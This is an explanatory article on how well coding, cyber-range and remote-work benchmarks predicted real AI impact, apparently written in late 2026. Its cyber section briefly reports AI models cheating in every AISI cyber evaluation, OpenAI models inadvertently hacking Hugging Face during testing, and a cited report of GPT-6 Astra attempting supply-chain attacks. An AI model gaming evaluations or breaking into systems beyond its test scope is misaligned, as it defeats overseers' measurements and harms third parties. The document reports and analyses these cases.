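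The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton released in 2023. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a user's bug report or feature request, that a programmer has already resolved. The AI receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the programmer's change, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. A program, rather than a human reviewer, then grades the edit by running the project's tests. The edited code must pass every test that failed before the programmer's change and passed after it, without breaking any that already passed.

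The best model solved about 2% of the tasks in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers check the tasks and published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 they judged sound. According to a comment on the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), the best score was about 64% in April 2025 and 75% that August. It reached about 81% in November. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, after finding that many of the remaining tasks had faulty tests and that models had seen some of the answers in training.

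### Measuring tasks in human hours

A score of 81% doesn't show how large a job an AI can do. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a more intuitive measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

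METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then gives each AI six tries at every task and fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success *p* from the task's length *t*. In terms of odds, the curve is

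$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta},$$

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people half an hour and 20% of tasks that take them eight hours. The odds fall from 4:1 to 1:4 over four doublings of length, so they halve with each doubling and β is 1.

| Time a skilled person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
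|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4:1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2:1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1:1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1:2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1:4 | 20% |

This AI has a 50% time horizon of two hours and an 80% time horizon of half an hour. Real models are similar. In August 2025, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.8.

The horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long an AI works on them. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An AI's chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being even on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

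The human times also come from people who are new to the code, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. In its original study, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. The record horizon in early 2025, 50 minutes, may therefore correspond to only three to ten minutes of a maintainer's work.

### The trend, and a shortage of long tasks

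GPT-2's horizon was two seconds in 2019. Horizons then doubled about every seven months until 2024, and faster after that. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

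Forecasters who extended the old trend were too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits Ajeya Cotra's prediction of a 24-hour time horizon at the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours, about a working week. Within weeks of that prediction, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the previous record. The result for the year is at or near the top of her range.

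The measurements had become very uncertain by then. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying of the noise that "we really mean it". For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In May METR declared measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and in November it added much longer tasks.

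With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions reports that correcting a statistical mistake shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. The trend is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

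Even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings can be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent doublings more impressive than those of 2023 and 2024.

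### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

A code change can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, for example because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or solves the problem in a way that causes trouble later. In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. Researchers reviewed a sample of the passing solutions and found that none could be added to the project without further work, which they estimated at about 26 minutes per solution on average.

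A larger METR study in March 2026 used SWE-bench itself. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI models and 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human repairs, so their judgments were fairly noisy. Even after adjustment for this noise, they would not have merged about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. A model that scores 80% might therefore produce acceptable repairs for about 40% of the tasks.

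The benchmark still has some use despite that big discount. A repair that maintainers wouldn't merge can still save a programmer time if it needs only a few changes, and the best models kept improving on both the maintainers' judgments and the tests. The studies covered models up to late 2025, so the discount may be different for current models.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested judgment more directly. METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models could do a week's worth of programming, so holistic tasks remain harder for AI even within a single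 field and when no physical work is involved.

### Programmers who were slower than they thought

The most direct test of whether coding scores translate into productivity is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most of them an hour or two long. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster.

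Coding models were already solving more than 60% of SWE-bench Verified at the time. The developers knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help than the contractors whose completion times METR used as its human baseline. They also had to read and correct the AI's code to meet their projects' standards, which SWE-bench doesn't require. The result is little evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code, but it was good evidence that high scores did not yet mean faster work for experts.

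METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, working on more than 800 tasks. METR's February 2026 update on this trial gives estimates in the opposite direction from the first trial's result.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of them, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
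| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include no change. But METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up by more than the estimates show. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other programmers declined to take part for the same reason, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The tasks and people that AI helps most were therefore missing from the data. The estimate moved partly because the tools improved, but this trial cannot show by how much.

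Surveys are easier to run than trials but less reliable. In METR's May 2026 survey report, the median estimate among 349 technical workers was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who uses AI to make an attractive chart in minutes may save hours of work that they would never have done by hand. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

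METR later tried giving everyone the same task, so that nobody could avoid tasks they disliked. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent up to eight hours speeding up a script that trains AI models. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic released the two models only about four months apart. The pilot suggests that better models now make skilled people noticeably faster. It doesn't show how much either model helps with ordinary work, because it compared one AI with another on a task whose result is easy to measure.

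### AI research at Anthropic

AI companies have changed how they write software much faster than most employers. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was much too early for the world as a whole. According to METR's February update, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounted for about 4% of contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. But by the end of 2025, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, according to Kwa (2026).

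The share of code is a poor measure of research, since companies can produce a lot of code without learning much from it. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8,$$

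so each researcher would get about 2.8 times as much done. The result changes surprisingly little if coding and other research work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. It changes more if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, AI-assisted solutions had about 1.8 times as many lines, though the interval was wide, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to around 2. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and noted that others at METR disagreed.

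METR then assessed Anthropic from inside and concluded, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on computing, staffing and AI use.

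The main public evidence is an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses put the ratio between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped at the start. On these figures, the index is rising 90% faster than before, and AI accounts for roughly 70 of those 90 percentage points.

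Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying that it could help competitors. The evidence that remains public is a benchmark index, so it would be partly circular to use its faster rise as proof that coding benchmarks predicted faster AI research. The increase in code, the fixed-task pilot and METR's access to the redacted evidence make the conclusion more credible, but they don't replace a published measure of research progress.

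Anthropic's statements moved towards METR's estimate. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and that it considered more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models.

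### How much faster must the researchers be?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. AI improves both because companies use more computing power to train it and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each source contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units without faster growth in computing power, progress from better algorithms must triple, from one unit to three.

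Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, and companies can't run more experiments, progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of labour. Tripling it would require

$$3^2 = 9$$

times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimates, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine. She then raises it to perhaps ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about 12 times.

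Cotra's estimate of ten is four times Kwa's 2.5. Some of the difference reflects real change since the spring, when Kwa's data were collected, and Kwa counted only help with coding. But Cotra's number depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If labour matters more than computing, or if AI helps researchers choose better experiments, a smaller gain in labour would be enough. Together, the two estimates are better evidence that AI substantially speeds up researchers than of the exact size of the speedup.

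### Large tasks that are easy to check

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains why AI can do some enormous programming jobs but still struggles with ordinary research. He separates software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and need no new ideas, from the rest. As of March 2026, he thought public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on the easy-to-check tasks, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long.

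On such a task, the AI can write its own tests, try something, see what fails and repeat. A bad decision rarely ruins the work because the next round of tests exposes it. An AI that always notices and recovers from its mistakes could in principle complete tasks of any length, which weakens the usual argument that errors must accumulate over a long job.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. The AI did about 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code quality was low. On an AI research problem that people had already optimised well, it made a few days to a little over a week of progress. It spent most of its effort on small adjustments, chose its ideas poorly and wasted time waiting for experiments to finish.

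Most AI research is closer to the second case. A company can easily check whether a faster version of a program gives the same answers, but it may need an expensive training run to find out whether a new method works, so somebody has to judge which methods to try. Greenblatt thought that this judgment was improving considerably more slowly than AI's general ability to act as an agent. Even so, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, because fast engineers with mediocre judgment would still speed up much of the work.

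Data from inside AI companies support some caution about benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons implied by benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Greenblatt had estimated in the spring that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were only two to three times shorter than on METR's suite. Naam's comparison uses extrapolated rather than measured METR horizons, which probably exaggerates the gap, but this does not easily explain a factor of 33.

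Ege Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox put AI research among the earlier tasks to be automated, but he also expects slower effects. He has long argued that computing power for experiments limits progress, so adding more automated researchers soon brings little. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. His view is compatible with METR's finding, because a doubling of progress could be real and then level off. METR's public report identified no such bottleneck, though Anthropic redacted most of the report's discussion of the subject.

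### Whether the coding scores gave warning

Coding benchmark scores correctly predicted the direction of change. As they rose, AI went from slowing experienced programmers down to probably speeding them up, and then to contributing substantially to AI research. The time horizon shows the order of these changes.

| Period | Longest 50% time horizon | Evidence from real work |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About an hour | Experienced developers 19% slower with AI |
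| Late 2025 | About 5 hours | Developers probably faster; Anthropic's code per contributor at 2.5 times its old level |
| Early 2026 | 12 to 16 hours or more | Code per contributor at 5.8 times |
| Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Code per contributor at 8 times |
| Autumn 2026 | About 40 hours | Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast |

The timing was much less clear. Expert programmers began to benefit roughly half a year to a year after models passed 60% on SWE-bench Verified in early 2025, though one could reasonably have expected programmers to benefit immediately. SWE-bench was nearly saturated when the larger changes at Anthropic began. Time horizons stayed useful for longer because METR could add harder tasks, though it had too few of these for most of 2026. AI has still not passed Marcus's test of 10,000 bug-free lines as worded, so the test did not help predict when these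 changes would come.

Even people who followed the scores closely misjudged AI's effect on research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench by that August. The actual score was 75%, which made the scenario look too aggressive, and one reader took GPT-5's short 80% time horizon as strong evidence against it. Fifteen months later, Mowshowitz judged that the acceleration METR had found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario.

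## Simulated network attacks and real security

AI that can repair software can also search it for faults that would let an attacker in. Hacking ability matters strategically in its own right, but testers can't responsibly measure it by having an AI attack real companies, so they use simulations. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI's hacking ability since 2023. Skeptics had no part in choosing its tests. The tests involve no physical work, and each has a definite pass-or-fail goal.

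### From puzzles to company networks

The simplest tests are "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the AI must find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any at that level.

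A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) says that puzzles were also unrealistic and seldom included the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI therefore began building *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an AI has to attack from start to finish. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

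| Test | Goal | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Retrieve one hidden answer | Other machines, long plans, defenders |
| The Last Ones | Take over a small, weakly defended company network | Defensive software, defenders, any penalty for setting off alarms |
| Zero Energy | Take control of the research part of a hardened company network | A security team, cloud services, real users |

The missing penalty for noise could matter a great deal. Suppose an AI would complete all 32 steps if left alone, but each step has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who throws it out. Its chance of finishing falls to

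$$0.95^{32} \approx 19\%.$$

The tests also have no real consequences, whereas a criminal whose attack fails may lose access for good or go to prison, and a successful attack may do far more damage than intended.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of its 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

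Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted route for the AI to find. AISI published the result on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

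| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 78% chance of success on each run would solve all twelve only about 5% of the time.

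The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same help. The network had automatic protection on its computers but nobody to respond to an alarm. One important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Most organisations use cloud services, which the range lacked. But a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the models might have improved the models' results.

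AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Under criteria OpenAI set out in August, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly evidence of the second ability.

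### Mythos Preview outside the tests

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. For a time, access was uneven even within the US government. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the National Security Agency had the model but CISA, the agency responsible for protecting civilian networks, did not.

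Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguished finding a software flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to make the software misbehave. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

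Some people had argued that the two models were equally good, a view Epoch attributed partly to comparisons with an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to saturated benchmarks. Newer tests such as ExploitBench, which is based on 41 real flaws in a browser component, showed a clear gap between them. But by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

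The practical gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Across 21 notable organisations with access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more simply because they searched harder. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl, which suggests that earlier models were good at finding flaws too.

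Epoch concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgments of which flaws mattered. Both save experts a lot of time. Most of this would not have shown up in the benchmarks, since hardly any of them measured discovery separately.

### Do the simulations overstate the danger?

Skeptics can point out that GPT-5.5 went on general release without causing a catastrophe, although it completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found limits to what that model could do against real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "elite" ones. AISI has found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a pass doesn't always mean that the model did what the designers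 wanted to measure.

For most of the year, the record of real attacks also seemed to support the skeptics. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates by late September, but that attacks had not risen comparably. In early November, experts still had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

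This quiet period was weaker evidence against the test results than it looked. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, other companies had put safeguards on their models, and defenders were fixing flaws quickly. Attacks would probably have been rare even if the models were as capable as the tests suggested.

Accidents during testing were better evidence, because they showed that models could break into systems nobody had built as a test. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In July, for example, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In most cases, though, the models got in by basic means, so the accidents are weak evidence of what they could do against well-defended targets.

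On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers mostly combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. They exploited only familiar weaknesses, and their activity was noisy enough to detect easily. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

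The skeptics were therefore right that Mythos Preview would not bring immediate disaster, and nobody has publicly documented a criminal attack as difficult as Zero Energy. But the simulations correctly predicted the direction of change. A low success rate can be enough for an attacker, as it is in mathematics. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000, and even the 19% success rate in the earlier example would produce about 19 break-ins.

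The tests hardly address the balance between attack and defence. Only one of the benchmarks in Epoch's index was explicitly about defence. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely because they can easily tell whether an attack has worked. Defenders often can't tell whether a measure has worked, and a bad one can shut down the business they are protecting. Defence is therefore closer to a holistic task than attack is. Because defenders control the systems, the NCSC still expects them to keep a structural advantage, provided that they invest in using it.

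### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) described two advances its researchers made with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

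The results also differed in how easily outsiders could check them. In Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green noted that anyone could run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up, and even a computer-checked proof would need experts to confirm that it proved the right statement.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies describe the weaknesses as mathematical and say they have always existed (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies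 are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, but the response suggests that they matter. The companies had planned to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years' time, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. The US government, which they had told first, called for everyone to move faster. The discovery came at a convenient time, because the switch was already under way. Willison (2026) quotes Green as saying in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", unless AI undermined all the hard problems cryptography depends on.

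The simulated networks gave little specific warning of the discoveries, since they mainly test whether an AI can attack a company, not whether it can find new mathematics. The July paper was a much better sign. It came about four months before the announcement, though its true lead time was shorter because the companies had made the discoveries some time earlier. AI's earlier results in pure mathematics were also a sign, but they could not show which cryptography was at risk.

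### How many months of warning?

The table shows the number of months from each test result to the Hugging Face breach and to the start of the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported.

| Test result | Date | Months before the breach (July 2026) | Months before the rise in attacks (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success on expert puzzles | About April 2025 | 15 | 17 |
| First completion of The Last Ones | April 2026 | 3 | 5 |
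| Zero Energy solved | November 2026 | None | None |

The puzzles gave the earliest warning but left the timing vague. AISI tried to make the timing more precise by estimating 80% time horizons for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

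Part of the surprise came from the way AISI ran its puzzles. To keep results comparable over time, it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could reliably do tasks that took an expert 16 minutes. The Last Ones, at 20 hours, is 75 times as long, or about 6.2 doublings, which would take 29 months at the faster rate. Mythos Preview completed the range about six months after Sonnet 4.5's release, although it used 40 times as many tokens and succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. Results under a fixed token limit can therefore understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

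The Last Ones gave less advance notice but was more useful as a warning. Defenders who took the April result seriously had three to five months to fix known weaknesses, the kind most attackers went on to exploit. AISI also took care to apply the result only to small, weakly defended networks. In August, only weeks before attacks rose, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

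Zero Energy came too late to predict any of these events, and GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for nearly three months when AISI published the result. Building the range took about as long as AI's abilities took to double, by AISI's February estimate. OpenAI's own tests were faster. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that they led OpenAI to delay Astra's release. The delay gave defenders at least a few extra weeks.

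But Zero Energy may still give warning of attacks on well-defended networks. In July AISI found that leading open models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open models will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, one to four months after AISI published its result for Astra. It may not hold, because the July finding did not show whether open models would reproduce the latest jumps.

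No physical task would have given this warning. Robots were about equally likely to struggle with orange peel and duvet covers whether or not AI was learning to attack networks. Open-ended judgments by professionals, such as Mozilla's, were useful, but they came no earlier than the simulations because the professionals first needed access to Mythos Preview. Marcus's list, on which he still counted no successes in September, gave no warning either. The most relevant task on the list was writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. An AI that fails this task by making a single mistake could still be able to attack a network, because an attacker may need to find only one bug.

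## Paid remote work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and revenue

Researchers have built benchmarks from work that people do for a living to measure how much of it AI can do. Two from autumn 2025 gave almost opposite impressions. The best model on OpenAI's GDPval matched or beat experienced professionals in nearly half of the comparisons. The best system on the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, completed only 2.5% of the projects.

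AI researchers, not skeptics, assembled GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Each has a fixed set of tasks, but people judge every piece of work as a whole. Neither includes physical work, so they help show how AI does on holistic tasks when it isn't limited by robotics.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counts as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, involve working on a computer. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

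Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished product. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation. The median task in the subset takes a professional five hours.

Other experts in the same occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The grading isn't perfectly blind, since Grok's work, for example, sometimes included the model's name. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

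On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work, and GPT-5 about 39%. A score of 50% would mean roughly that experts had no overall preference between the model's work and a professional's. GDPval leaves out work that depends on conversations, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge, so a score of 50% would not mean that AI could do half of the job.

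GPT-5's work was often acceptable even when it lost to the professional's. Other experts reviewed a sample of these losses and rated about 29% as bad or worse, including 3% as catastrophic (a wrong diagnosis, for instance). They rated 23% as better than the professional's work, and most of the rest as acceptable but weaker.

GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but somebody has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the time for an expert who tries the model once, reviews its work, and does the whole task by hand if the work isn't good enough. The model takes about 4.5 minutes, the review 109 and the task itself 404, so with GPT-5 the expected total is

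$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes.}$$

The expert is therefore only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. On these figures, a model saves time only if its work is good enough more than about 28% of the time. GPT-4o's work was good enough 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed experts down. Even a model that never failed would make them only 3.6 times as fast if each review still took 109 minutes. People checking work on their own projects would probably need less time.

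### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. They dropped categories that usually require physical work, a team, contact with the client, or a long wait to see whether the work succeeded. They paid freelancers in the remaining 43 categories an average of $41 to hand over a past project, with the client's brief, input files and finished product. They added some projects from outside Upwork.

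The freelancers initially supplied 550 projects. After several rounds of checks, the final set had 240 projects, some from other sources, in 23 categories. They include architectural plans, 3D models of jewellery, animated advertisements and video games. The people who did the work reported how long it took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few cost over $10,000, and the full set cost about $144,000.

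Three evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers had tried detailed checklists first, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. If two people each passed 2.5% of the projects at random, they would agree on

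$$0.975^2 + 0.025^2 \approx 95\%$$

of them. It is more reassuring that the researchers rechecked every pass, and that they found no wrongly rejected work when they re-examined 50 random projects.

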